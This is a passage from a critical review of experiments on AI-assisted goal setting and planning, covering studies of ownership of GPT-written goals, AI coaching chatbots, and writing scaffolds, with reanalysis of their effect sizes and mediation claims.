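Positive effect sizes mean that people who wrote their own goals gave higher ratings. The difference in clarity is small enough to be due to chance.

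An effect size of this kind, known as Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For ownership, the standard deviations were 0.86 for people with their own goals and 1.90 for people with AI-written ones, so the calculation, treating the groups as equal in size, is:

- Difference between the averages: 6.22 − 4.19 = 2.03
- Combined spread: √((0.86² + 1.90²) / 2) = 1.47
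- Effect size: 2.03 / 1.47 = 1.38

This matches the published figure. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The two spreads show that nearly everyone who wrote their own goals felt they owned them, while reactions to AI-written goals varied widely. Some people felt the model's goals were very much their own and others felt hardly any connection to them, so the average of 4.19 describes neither reaction well.

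People found the AI-written goals easier but felt less capable of achieving them. Chi and colleagues had expected better-formed goals to make people at least as confident of success, which psychologists call self-efficacy. The drop may be partly because people were asked whether they could accomplish the goal "in the stated time frame", and GPT-5.2 had to set a deadline without access to anyone's calendar. The nurse could think a course was well within her abilities and still doubt that she would finish it by June.

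Two weeks later, 332 participants came back, in similar proportions from both groups. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete action toward two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those whose goals the AI had written. On average, people had acted on 1.95 of their three goals if they had written them and 1.43 if they hadn't. People who wrote their own goals also remembered them more accurately, even though the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines, which might have made them easier to remember.

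People's sense of ownership over the AI's goals had barely changed, averaging 4.23. The gap between the groups narrowed a little, but only because average ownership among people who wrote their own goals fell from 6.22 to 5.84. Commitment also fell more for people's own goals (0.41 points) than for the AI's (0.05). Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a floor effect, meaning that commitment was already too low to fall much further. But commitment to the AI's goals was 4.53, which is above the middle of the scale. More likely, people were enthusiastic about their own goals while writing them, and some of that enthusiasm wore off.

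Still, nearly half of the people with AI-written goals had acted on at least two of them, which is quite a lot for goals they hadn't asked for and a model had written in a single attempt. The experiment had no group without goals, so it doesn't show whether AI-written goals are better than none. That comparison matters more than the one with self-written goals for someone who would otherwise put off thinking about her career for another year.

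### Choosing a goal and putting it into words

Chi and colleagues say their experiment isolates authorship, because both groups wrote the same kind of reflection and differed only in where the final text came from. But people with AI-written goals hadn't chosen what the goals were about, hadn't written them and couldn't change them. Any of these could have lowered their sense of ownership, and the experiment measured only their combined effect. These participants had less control than even the nurse who asks for a complete plan, since she can refuse it or ask for something else.

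GPT-5.2 also had very little information to work with, because the participants had written about their past year and not about what they wanted next. Someone could fill 100 words with a house move and a difficult boss and never mention that she hopes to spend more time with her sister. She could include that hope if she wrote her own goals, but the model would probably give her a goal about boundaries at work.

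The importance ratings suggest that this happened often. People rated the statement "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want", which is about fit. Scores fell from 6.30 to 4.92 when the model wrote the goals, perhaps partly because it picked the wrong ones. Chi and colleagues argue instead that people valued the goals less because they felt less ownership of them. The reverse is at least as plausible, since people may say a goal isn't theirs because it isn't what they want. They answered both questions in the same session, so we can't tell from their answers which came first.

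It would help to study choosing a goal and wording it separately. Some people could choose their own goals and let a model word them, while others worded goals the model had chosen. If the first group felt nearly as much ownership of their goals as people who did both themselves, then ownership would depend mainly on choosing the goal, and the nurse could safely let an assistant tidy up her phrasing.

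Chi and colleagues acknowledge some of this, saying that they tested only one point in a larger range of designs and that real tools often involve some back-and-forth. They also suggest that an assistant with access to a person's history and values might write goals that feel more like the person's own. They argue that the retyping would, if anything, have made the loss of ownership look smaller than it is. That may be right if typing every word makes people feel more involved, but copying out a promise that someone else has written in your name may also have made the goals feel more imposed.

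### What people feel about text that an AI wrote

Research on AI-written text gives some idea of how much choosing and wording each matter. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people produced postcards from New York in four ways: writing one themselves, changing up to 30 words of one by GPT-3, choosing one of three by GPT-3, and being given one by GPT-3. They felt much more ownership of the postcards they had written themselves, but ownership did not differ detectably among the other three methods. Editing gave them a greater sense of control, while choosing from three gave them no more than being given one.

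This result is only weak evidence against the idea that choosing the goal is what matters. Picking one of three cheerful messages about the same city involves very little choice, and a study of 30 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The nurse's choice between data analysis and midwifery, by contrast, would affect how she spends the next twenty years.

Draxler and colleagues also asked people to publish their postcards on a website and fill in the author's name. For each of the AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI. The researchers use the term "AI ghostwriter effect" for people putting their names to an AI's text even though they don't feel that they own it. Similarly, the nurse might tell her friends about "my five-year plan" without feeling that the plan is hers. So people calling a goal their own is weak evidence that they feel it is.

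In a second study, with 96 people, Draxler and colleagues told participants that some of the postcards came from a human ghostwriter. Participants were more inclined to say that a text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was human. In the goal experiment, people knew that an AI had written their goals, and nobody got goals from a human coach, so some of the low ownership might have come from a dislike of AI, as Chi and colleagues recognize. But the postcard results suggest that people would have felt no more ownership, and perhaps less, if a person had written their goals, so the low ownership may have come less from the use of AI than from having someone else write the goals.

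In the postcard study, Draxler and colleagues adapted GPT-3 to the writing of half of the 30 people and found no sign that this increased their sense of ownership. This is only mildly discouraging about assistants that know a user well, because imitating how someone writes is much easier than knowing what they want.

People feel more ownership of AI-written text when they write longer prompts. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024), 31 people produced stories of 150 to 200 words, either alone or by writing prompts of different lengths for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

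| How people produced the story | Ownership (1–7) | Mental demand (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word prompt | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | 2.68 |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 3.90 |
| Wrote the story alone | 6.29 | 4.10 |

Writing the longest prompts was about as mentally demanding as writing the story, yet people felt considerably less ownership of the result. Effort alone evidently doesn't make a text feel like one's own, and the final wording matters too. When Joshi and Vogel had people write even longer prompts in a second experiment, ownership stopped rising. Participants in the goal experiment wrote at least 100 words of reflection and received 90 to 150 words of goals. Their average ownership score of 4.19 falls between the scores for the medium and long prompts. The two questionnaires differ, so this may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that people felt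 partial ownership because they had supplied some of the material.

Other studies of writing have had similar results. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which AI suggestions of whole paragraphs reduced writers' sense of ownership more than suggestions of single sentences did. Writers also felt more ownership when they inserted the suggestions by hand than when software inserted them automatically.

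However, a loss of ownership doesn't necessarily mean people think less. In *Support Or Substitution*, Freise and Moritz (2026) gave some of their 136 participants access to ChatGPT for problem-solving tasks. Those participants performed better and felt less ownership of their solutions, but they did not report significantly less mental demand. Chi and colleagues didn't measure how much their participants thought about their goals, so their results are better evidence of whether people care about goals an assistant wrote than of how hard people think about them.

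The writing studies may also overstate how much wording matters for goals, because a goal can stay the same when it is completely reworded, whereas a story more or less consists of its words. The nurse, for example, probably doesn't care whether her goal is to "finish" a course or to "complete" it.

### Whether ownership explains what people did

According to Chi and colleagues, people acted less on the AI-written goals because they felt less ownership of them, and the quality of the goals did not affect their motivation. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that runs through a measured variable and the remainder. The part that ran through ownership was 84% to 108% of the effect on commitment, importance and confidence in reaching the goals. A share above 100% means that, among people who felt equal ownership, those with AI-written goals scored slightly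 higher on that measure.

Ownership accounted for only 32% of the effect on action, and that estimate is very imprecise. The effect of writing their own goals that ran through ownership multiplied people's odds of acting by about 1.5 (0.41 on the log-odds scale). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 2.25 (0.02 to 0.81 in log-odds), so ownership may explain a good part of the difference in behavior or almost none of it.

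The more basic problem is that the experiment randomized who wrote the goals but not how much ownership people felt. Chi and colleagues reply that they measured ownership before anyone had a chance to act, which in their view makes the causal direction unambiguous. This timing means that acting on a goal during those two weeks could not have raised the earlier ownership ratings, but a third factor could still have influenced both ownership and action.

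A participant might have joined a running club in December. In January he writes that he wants to run five kilometers by April, and he feels that the goal is entirely his. Two weeks later he truthfully reports that he has been for a run. His sense of ownership predicts the run, but joining the club explains both. Chi and colleagues excluded people who had already made New Year's resolutions, but this wouldn't exclude someone who had started a project without making a resolution. A model could also write a goal about a project already under way, but only if the person had mentioned it in the reflection.

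Participants also needed only one concrete action to count as having acted on a goal. They answered yes or no for each goal, and described the action if they said yes. A vague goal makes it easier to say yes. Someone who wants to be closer to her family can count one long phone call, while someone whose goal is to call her parents every Sunday at six may say no if she called only once in two weeks. People's own goals were on average less specific than the model's, so some of the difference in action could come from what people counted as an action.

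Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and did not observe what people achieved. They respond to the concern that participants said what researchers wanted to hear by pointing out that ownership predicted later action. But the same people reported both ownership and action, and someone who said in January that a goal wasn't really hers would look consistent if she later said she had ignored it.

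The finding that quality had no effect on motivation is weaker than it seems. GPT-5.2's goals all scored close to 4.69, with a standard deviation of only 0.14, and few people scored as well by themselves. A goal's SMART score was therefore usually enough to guess who had written it, which makes it hard to separate the effect of quality from the effect of authorship statistically. A better test would include some badly formed AI goals and some well-formed human ones.

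The main comparison still holds because people were randomly assigned to receive AI-written goals. Receiving them almost certainly caused the lower commitment, and probably also much of the 26-point gap in reported action. This supports the worry that when an assistant sets people's goals, they skip thinking that would have helped them. It is still unclear whether the helpful part was choosing the goals, putting them into words, or being free to say no.

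### People who doubt themselves

Before the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire about their general self-efficacy, or how capable they felt of dealing with whatever came up. The less capable they felt, the more ownership they lost when the model wrote their goals. Chi and colleagues estimate that the loss was about 55% larger for people one standard deviation below the average in general self-efficacy than for people one standard deviation above it. The average loss was about two points on the seven-point scale, so this works out to roughly 2.5 points for the less confident people and 1.6 for the more confident ones.

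Chi and colleagues see a paradox here, because the people who lose the most are also the most likely to ask an AI for help. They didn't test the claim about who asks for help, and one of the two works they cite for it is from 1997, long before chatbots could write people's goals. The claim is still plausible because, as Florean noted, people with less confidence are more willing to offload.

The result could partly be an artifact of the scale, though. People who wrote their own goals gave ownership ratings close to the maximum of seven, which left confident people little room to score higher than doubtful ones. People with AI-written goals had plenty of room, so the same pattern would appear if confident people tend to rate everything higher. Even if the result is real, differences in self-efficacy explained only another 1.5% of the variation in ownership, which is too little to predict how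 any particular person will react to an AI's suggestions.

### An earlier failure, and plans that people want to carry out

Software dampened people's enthusiasm for their goals even before language models did. In *A cautionary tale about AI-generated goal suggestions*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe a prototype goal-setting assistant they built shortly before ChatGPT appeared. They tested it on 259 people, comparing its suggestions with random suggestions and with no help. They had found their algorithm intuitively compelling, but it harmed both the quality of people's goals and their motivation to pursue them. They concluded that such a system needs to be designed to achieve what its designers actually want and to preserve users' sense of autonomy, and that people need help judging how valuable different goals are to them.

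Lieder and colleagues measured quality by asking people about their own goals, while Chi and colleagues used a SMART rubric, so the two studies together don't show that AI has since solved the problem of quality and left only the problem of motivation. When participants in the newer experiment rated clarity for themselves, the AI's goals had no significant advantage. GPT-5.2 writes better-formed goals than most people do, but knowing which goals are worth having is harder, and a SMART score barely measures it.

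How people feel about a plan may matter as well as how they feel about the goal. In *Owning the plan*, Holding, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) studied implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". The nurse might plan that if her children are asleep by eight, she will open her course notes. The researchers had 379 university students set personal goals and write if-then plans for two of those goals. At the end of the semester, the students rated how much they were carrying out each plan because they found it interesting or meaningful, how often they had used it, and how much progress they had made.

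Students who found their plans more interesting or meaningful reported slightly more progress, even after allowing for how they had felt about the goal at the start. They were also less likely to feel torn between carrying on and giving up. Students who used their plans more often also reported more progress, particularly when they valued the plans. Progress correlated more strongly with how often students used a plan (0.46) than with how much they valued it (0.16). The study didn't involve AI, and it doesn't show what would have happened if someone else had written the plans.

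Holding and colleagues say they can't tell cause from effect, because the students rated their plans and their progress at the same time. Success may make people fonder of the plan that led to it. Another of their results supports this possibility. Students' motivation for their goals at the start of the semester had a correlation of 0.10 with their eventual progress, while their motivation at the end had a correlation of 0.26. Part of the link is probably that doing well made students care more. If so, the nurse might warm to an assistant's plan if the first few weeks went well, although the average ratings of GPT-5.2's goals didn't show this effect after two weeks.

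All the students had written their own plans, yet on a scale from 0 to 100 they rated them only 56 on average for how interesting and meaningful they were. People can evidently write a plan themselves and still be lukewarm about carrying it out. How someone is asked for a plan may also matter. In an earlier experiment that Holding and colleagues describe, people made more progress when the instructions for writing an if-then plan acknowledged their point of view and emphasized choice than when the instructions used pressuring, perfectionist language.

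## What happens when the assistant asks questions and the person writes the goal

An assistant can help a person set a goal by asking what she wants, by when and why, while she writes the goal herself. Michel Schimpf, a researcher at Cambridge, has tested this kind of help in two randomized experiments, working with different colleagues on each. People questioned by a chatbot set better-formed goals, and in the experiment that included a follow-up, they made more progress than people who had no help. But they were no more committed to their goals, and people who answered similar questions on a written form made about as much progress.

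### Guidance, suggestions and feedback

Suppose someone tells an assistant that she wants to run a marathon. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of help she might get.

The assistant guides the person by asking a series of questions in a set order. It might ask whether they want to learn how to train or to achieve a particular result, then what date they have in mind, how they will measure success, and what they will do to get there. A simple script can do this without a language model, because the next question doesn't depend on the person's answer.

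Suggestions are examples that the assistant offers before the person writes anything. Based on her interest in marathons, it might propose that she compare three training plans by Friday, a goal she could copy, adapt or ignore.

The assistant gives feedback after the person has written something. If she writes that she will run a marathon "soon", the assistant points out that this isn't a date and asks for one. Because she has to fill the gap herself, she does more to specify her goal than she might have alone. If the assistant offered suggestions instead, some of the goal's content may come from the assistant.

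All three can also help with implementation intentions, the if-then plans that the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer recommends. "I want to run a marathon" doesn't specify what to do on any particular day. "If I get home from work on Monday, I will change my shoes and run around the park" ties an action to a situation the runner is bound to meet. Arriving home is then meant to prompt the run more or less automatically, so the thought that goes into the plan saves some thought later. Schimpf and colleagues cite evidence that plans work less well when people make them alone than when they have professional guidance, so an assistant might be useful here.

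### Five chatbots compared

In December 2024, Schimpf and colleagues randomly assigned 543 people in the UK to one of five chatbots. Everyone set a personal goal and wrote an if-then plan for it, usually in 10 to 15 minutes. The most basic chatbot worked like a form, with two fixed messages explaining what makes a good goal and a good plan. Another gave scripted guidance. The other three ran on GPT-4o and added suggestions, feedback or both to that scripted guidance.

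Coders gave each goal up to two points for a precise deadline and two for a measurable outcome. They gave a plan one point each for its if-then form, a suitable action, a time and a place.

| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Quality of if-then plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act (slider) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
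| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

The researchers measured effects with r, for which 0.1 is conventionally small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Compared with the fixed messages, guidance made goals more specific (r = 0.23) and improved plans (r = 0.40). Feedback improved both further (r = 0.29 and 0.50, respectively). Adding suggestions to feedback made goals slightly more specific (r = 0.14, only just significant) but did not improve the plans. None of the features led people to rate their goals as more difficult, although difficult goals are better according to goal-setting theory.

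The large effect of feedback is less impressive than it looks because the chatbot checked for the same things the coders scored. Its instructions required an exact date and a measurable outcome, such as running 5k in under 20 minutes, and the coders' guide used the same run as an example of a top score. The chatbot didn't move on until it rated both as present. The coders also scored plans strictly on form. Someone who wrote that she would run tomorrow at 6pm got zero because she hadn't used an if-then sentence. Some of the improvement in plans must have come from people learning the format.

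Still, the people who got feedback had to supply the missing parts themselves, because the researchers had told that chatbot not to offer examples or add information of its own. It's hard to choose a date for a marathon without thinking about how long the training will take. Many people who saw only the fixed messages never set a date for their goal.

The scripted chatbot showed people general examples, including one about swimming, and the suggestions replaced these with examples tailored to the person's goal. The experiment therefore shows that tailoring the examples didn't help, not that examples are useless. Tailoring may even have done some harm, since plans were slightly worse with it (−0.15). Schimpf and colleagues tested only for improvement, but an ordinary two-sided test would have found this drop significant before any correction for multiple tests. Perhaps the general examples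 were better models of an if-then sentence. Suggestions may be more useful when people need ideas than when they need to follow a format, and Schimpf and colleagues cite earlier studies of creative work in which suggestions helped.

### Whether lower commitment is a bad sign

People who used the chatbot with all three features were less inclined to act on their plans than people who saw the fixed messages (r = 0.24). They also seem to have been less committed to their goals, though the paper gives inconsistent figures. The results section gives a drop of 0.10 points, which could be due to chance, while an appendix gives a significant drop of 0.24. The group averages in the table fit the larger figure.

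Schimpf and colleagues suggest that lower commitment could protect people from sticking to goals that don't suit them. For example, someone who enthusiastically announces that she will run a marathon may lose interest once the assistant's questions lead her to pick a date in April and realize that she would have to train all winter. If she then drops the goal, she avoids months of training for a race she no longer wants to run.

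Their data give this explanation little support. If people had realized how much work their goals involved, they should have rated them as harder or less attainable. But people who had all three kinds of help rated their goals as somewhat less difficult than people who saw the fixed messages did (3.44 versus 3.75 on a five-point scale), and attainability ratings did not differ detectably among the five groups. People might instead have realized that they didn't much want what they had asked for. The experiment can't show whether they recognized that a goal was bad or were tired of answering a chatbot's questions.

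The drop in intention could also come partly from the question used to measure it, because it is easier to say yes to a vague action than to a precise one. This wouldn't explain the lower commitment, since the commitment questionnaire was about the goal, not the plan.

About half of the fall in both averages appeared with scripted guidance, which involved no language model. The differences are small, but they suggest that spelling out a goal may dampen people's enthusiasm regardless of who or what asks them to do it. Lower enthusiasm in the first 15 minutes matters much less if people go on to do more, but this experiment didn't follow up to see whether they did.

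### An AI coach, a questionnaire and no support

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults, nearly all in the UK or US, to three groups. Everyone set three career goals for the coming month and was followed up after two weeks. One group typed in their goals with no support. Another first answered written questions about their career so far, what energized them, their priorities and their constraints, and checked whether they wanted each goal or only felt they should pursue it. The third group talked for about 22 minutes with "Leon", an AI coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which covered much the same topics and then helped them formulate their goals.

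The final analysis included 323 people who had passed the attention checks and come back.

| Measure | No support | Questionnaire | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1–7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Felt guided through a structured reflection (1–7) | 1.85 | 4.13 | 4.45 |
| Goal specificity (0–4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Felt accountability after two weeks (1–7) | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.32 |

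People with the AI coach reported more progress than people with no support, with an effect size (d) of 0.33. Their advantage over the questionnaire group was only 0.08, which could easily be chance.

In the trial by Schimpf and colleagues, the questionnaire group had no AI, yet its average progress was 0.32 points above that of the group with no support, about three-quarters of the coach group's lead of 0.43. This makes the conversation with an AI a much less convincing explanation for the coach group's extra progress, though it would have been the natural one if the trial had compared the coach only with no support.

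That fraction is only a rough guide, because the questionnaire's lead over no support wasn't quite significant. The 0.11-point difference between the coach and the questionnaire is also very uncertain. Its standard error gives a plausible range of about −0.25 to 0.48, so the coach may have added nothing to the questions, or a fair amount.

The questionnaire group may also have ended up unusually diligent. Of the 84 people who failed to finish the first session, 53 were in that group, probably because the software made them spend at least 20 minutes on the questions. If the least patient people left, the average for those who remained would make the questionnaire look better than it was. Far fewer people dropped out of a conversation of similar length, which would be an advantage outside an experiment, where people aren't paid to finish. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy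 (CBT) using generative AI* reports a similar result from a six-week trial, in which people with AI support engaged more with their therapy exercises than people with digital workbooks but had no better clinical outcomes.

### Reflection or social pressure

Schimpf and colleagues think the coach's main contribution was felt accountability, the sense of having to answer to someone for what one does. Right after setting their goals, people rated statements about this, including one about whether the goal-setting system would hold them accountable. The coach's group scored higher than both the questionnaire group (d = 0.43) and the group with no support (d = 0.68). People could plausibly feel accountable to Leon even though they all knew it was software, since earlier research has found that people tend to apply social norms to machines that talk to them. Leon also invited people to check in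 later.

The argument that accountability produced progress rests on a mediation analysis of the coach and the questionnaire:

- Extra accountability with the coach: 0.51 points
- Extra progress that went with each point of accountability: 0.29 points
- Progress attributed to accountability: 0.51 × 0.29 = 0.15 points

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.04 to 0.31. Self-concordance, or how well the goals suited people, was much the same in all three groups, so it explained nothing. This is unsurprising because everyone chose their own goals, whereas Chi and colleagues had a model write people's goals for them.

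The paper's title presents accountability as the reason people made progress, which is more than the analysis supports. The 0.15 points are part of an overall difference that the trial didn't reliably detect. People with the coach clearly made more progress than people with no support, and the gap in accountability was wider in that comparison, so accountability should have explained more of the difference in progress. Instead, its indirect effect wasn't significant, and 0.39 of the 0.43 points remained after adjusting for both accountability and self-concordance. The researchers also didn't randomize how accountable people felt, just as Chi and colleagues didn't randomize ownership, so an earlier intention to work hard could explain both the feeling and the progress.

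Feelings of accountability also faded in the coach's group, falling by 0.63 points over just two weeks, a short time for a career goal. The group's lead over the questionnaire group shrank to a negligible 0.09.

The other explanation is that both the coach and the questionnaire made people think before they wrote. Both groups felt about equally guided through a structured reflection, and in a further, unplanned analysis, this feeling accounted for part of each group's advantage over no support. The evidence is again correlational, and it relies on a single question about whether guidance took place, not about how hard anyone thought. But this explanation fits the results better, because it predicts the similar progress that the two groups made.

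Better-formed goals can't have contributed much either. The coach group's goals scored more than twice as high for specificity as the questionnaire group's, yet the two groups made nearly the same progress.

If most of the benefit comes from reflection, the nurse could get much of it by writing answers to a list of questions. The assistant would be useful for getting her to think about her goal, whereas the usual worry about offloading is that she would think about it less. If most of the benefit comes from social pressure, it would last only while she expected someone to ask how things were going.

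The conversation seems to have affected which goals people chose, as well as how they worded them. Although everyone was supposed to set career goals, 40% of the goals in the coach's group were about other things, mostly fitness, money and leisure, compared with 13% with no support and 11% with the questionnaire. Leon's instructions were to follow people's own priorities if they resisted the career theme. Within the coach's group, people who set at least one non-career goal reported higher self-concordance than those who set only career goals (d = 0.44). Perhaps talking led people to reconsider what they wanted most, or perhaps many people in every group cared more about their fitness than their careers and only the coach let them say so.

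### Longer trials of AI coaching

Most trials of coaching by language models are short. For instance, *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) tested a coach with 30 students for one week. The coach asks students about their values, helps them set goals, and provides calendar reminders and check-ins.

The longest trial, reported in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022), followed students at a UK business school for ten months. Half of them could use Vici, an older kind of chatbot that followed a script. It asked how important and feasible their goals were, helped them decide on actions, and checked on their progress at least once a month. The students had named their goals before they were randomly assigned, so Vici could not have influenced their initial choice.

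Terblanche and colleagues multiplied students' ratings of their success by the difficulty of their goals. Both groups began at about 27, and after ten months the average was 41.1 with Vici and 35.0 without. This works out to an effect size of about 0.37, close to Leon's advantage over no support after two weeks. The result suggests that a chatbot's benefits can last if the check-ins continue. However, the analysis covered only the students who completed all eight surveys, 75 of the 134 with Vici and 73 of the 134 without. Students who used Vici more often also improved more, but doing well may have made them more willing to report back.

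Students who used Vici did about as well as students who had worked with human coaches in a separate trial two years earlier. Terblanche later helped run a direct comparison, with a different result. In *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) assigned 114 senior leaders at an education company to weekly sessions with a human coach, weekly sessions with a chatbot enhanced with generative AI, or a waiting list. Over about three months, only human coaching had substantial effects. They collected questionnaires from everyone, including people who had stopped their coaching, so selective dropout can't explain the result. But the groups were so small that the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as Leon's, so it is better evidence that the chatbot was worse than a good human coach than that the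 chatbot had no effect.

In the trial most like the comparison between Leon and the questionnaire, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, either with an AI coach or without one. People without the coach answered the same reflective questions in writing and made their weekly plans from a menu. Everyone wore an Apple Watch, so the researchers didn't have to rely on self-reports of activity. The share of participants who got the recommended 150 minutes of exercise a week doubled, from 36% to 72%, and the coach gave no detectable advantage. The study was too small to rule out a modest advantage, and it had no group without an app, so some of the increase may have come from taking part in a study.

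In interviews, people in both groups said that the weekly plan, the notifications and a garden on their phone's lock screen that grew as they exercised were mainly what kept them accountable. They rarely named the chatbot as the most useful feature, which is another reason to doubt that felt accountability depends on conversation. The chatbot may have had more effect on how people thought about exercise. Those who had it came to believe more strongly that their activity was good for them, and one participant said that the app kept asking why they wanted to exercise, which made it "helpful to constantly be thinking about that".

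A longer trial of current AI coaches is due to finish in July 2027. *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, registered by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compares certified human coaches with a generative AI coach in several organizations. It has no group that answers written questions without a coach, so it won't show how much of any benefit comes from the questions themselves.

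## Who breaks the task into steps

People who break a goal into steps usually discover things about it that they didn't know when they chose it. If someone else supplies the steps, they may never discover these things. The nurse runs this risk if she asks an assistant for monthly steps, even though that looks like the safest of the three ways she might use one, since she has already chosen her goal and stated it precisely.

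### What people find out by making a plan

Suppose the nurse plans on a notepad how to become a health data analyst within two years. She writes "take a statistics course" and "apply for jobs", then sees in job adverts that employers want examples of past work, so she needs a project in between. The course requires a reference from her ward manager, so she will have to tell the manager that she is thinking of leaving. These are dependencies, meaning one step can't happen until another has. She also runs into unknowns, such as whether the hospital would let her drop to four days a week. And she has to decide what counts as done, perhaps a job offer or the first month in which her new salary covers the rent.

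An assistant's plan could include most of this, and probably some things she would have missed, since a language model likely has more information than a nurse about how people get into data analysis. But the plan can't account for how her manager takes bad news unless she mentions it, and she may not think to until she reaches the step that depends on it. Someone who put a step into a plan herself also knows why it is there, which helps when she has to change the plan in month five.

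Kewenig and colleagues scored people's prompts for task decomposition. An undivided request such as "Write about climate change" scores lowest. A prompt scores higher if it names several parts of the task, and higher again if it puts them in order. The top score also requires at least two further features, such as saying which parts depend on others or which ones the user will do herself. Structure that the AI proposed counts as the user's own only if she changes it, adds to it or otherwise adopts it.

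This last rule helps clarify the difference between writing a plan, editing one and approving one. A person who writes a plan has to come up with every step. An editor starts from the assistant's steps and looks for problems, and she notices a bad step more easily than a missing one because nothing on the page points to the gap. Someone who approves a plan only has to decide that it is good enough, and could do that with a single click or after an hour of careful thought.

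### Planning before the draft

In their main experiment, Kewenig and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested a scaffold, which is support that structures a person's own thinking without doing it for them. They randomly assigned 297 American knowledge workers to two versions of a writing tool, both with an editable document and a chat window running on GPT-5.3. Everyone wrote two briefs, one on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and one on how a consulting firm's client should introduce hybrid working.

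In the version with the scaffold, participants typed a request and then had to fill in a panel before they got a draft. They entered what message they wanted to convey, who the reader was, what they wanted the reader to do, what the main aim was and how much depth they wanted. The model used these answers to generate ways to analyze the problem, a structure for the brief and points to consider, which appeared in a second panel. Participants could accept these, edit them or ask for different ones. Both groups used the plain version for the second brief.

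| Measure | Panels on first brief | No panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Workload on first brief (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Workload on second brief (1–10) | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Quality of prompts for second brief (0–39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Recalled topic of first brief | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Recalled topic of second brief | 54.4% | 38.0% |

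Another model, GPT-5.4, scored the briefs from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, such as the quality of the argument. Its first scores favored briefs with more headings, so the researchers removed all formatting and had it score them again. The group that had used the panels wrote better briefs, with an effect size (Hedges' g, similar to Cohen's d) of 0.29 on the first brief and 0.21 on the second. Both effects are small, amounting to less than a tenth of a point on the four-point scale.

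Human raters, who scored a sample of 107 briefs with the formatting intact, saw a much larger advantage of about 0.44 points on the first brief and 0.43 on the second. The advantage was largest for feasibility, which covers things like timelines, roles and how to measure success. One would expect breaking a task into steps to help with these. But GPT-5.4's scores showed no reliable difference in feasibility, so the human raters may have been responding partly to the layout.

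The first result is hard to interpret because the model wrote its draft using the participant's choices in the panels. A model with fuller instructions will often write a better brief even if the person has learned nothing. The second brief is a better test of whether people learned anything from the panels. The two groups spent almost the same time on it, so the panel group's advantage didn't come from working longer. People who had used the panels also stated the goal more clearly in their prompts and did more to break up the task.

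However, 119 of the 297 participants (40%) pasted at least half of the task reminder or the scenario description into their prompts, and the researchers scored them all zero. In the researchers' view, these people were delegating even the job of specifying the work, despite a bonus for the best briefs. People copied their instructions about as often in the chatbot experiments by Yu and colleagues.

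Pasting the scenario is a sensible way to give a model the background, so it isn't always a sign of thoughtlessness. Yet someone who pasted it and then added careful instructions still got zero. Fewer people pasted in the group that had used the panels (37% against 44%), but the difference could be due to chance. The published averages imply that people who didn't paste scored about 22.8 in the panel group and 19.7 in the other, so a little under half of the overall gap in prompt quality comes from how many people pasted rather than how well the others wrote.

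The evidence on recall is weaker. Only 159 people, about half of those eligible, answered the survey three days later. The panels multiplied the odds of remembering the first brief's topic by about five, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 21. It may be more striking that over half of the respondents who had used the plain tool could not say what their first brief had been about, even with lenient scoring.

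With the panels, people rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt 0.25 points less in control. Kewenig and colleagues call this "productive friction", meaning that the support takes more effort and seems less helpful but gives better results. Answers to their detailed workload questions suggest that much of the friction was not so productive. People found it about a point harder on a ten-point scale to prompt the AI, manage the tool and keep track of their ideas when they used the panels, and they felt more rushed and stressed. They did not find the topic reliably more demanding or report significantly more effort in developing their arguments. Thinking about the structure came closest to a reliable increase, at 0.6 points, but this too could be chance. If the panels had made people think much harder about the four-day week, we would expect these ratings to have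 risen most.

The experiment also leaves open whether people benefited from breaking down the task. Participants received the panels on goals and steps together, so we can't tell which one helped. On the second brief, the clearest improvement was in how well people framed the context and purpose, which has more to do with the goal than with the steps. Because the model generated the options, people could complete the second panel by accepting its suggestions, and there was no comparison to show whether those who edited them gained more.

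Both groups used AI, so the results don't show how either would compare with people who planned and wrote on their own. The researchers also didn't commit to their analyses in advance by preregistering the study, which matters because several important results, including the quality of the second brief and the improvement in decomposition, only just reached statistical significance. The evidence favors asking people to plan before they see a draft, but the lasting benefit is modest, and the researchers tested for it only minutes later.

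### Editing an agent's plan

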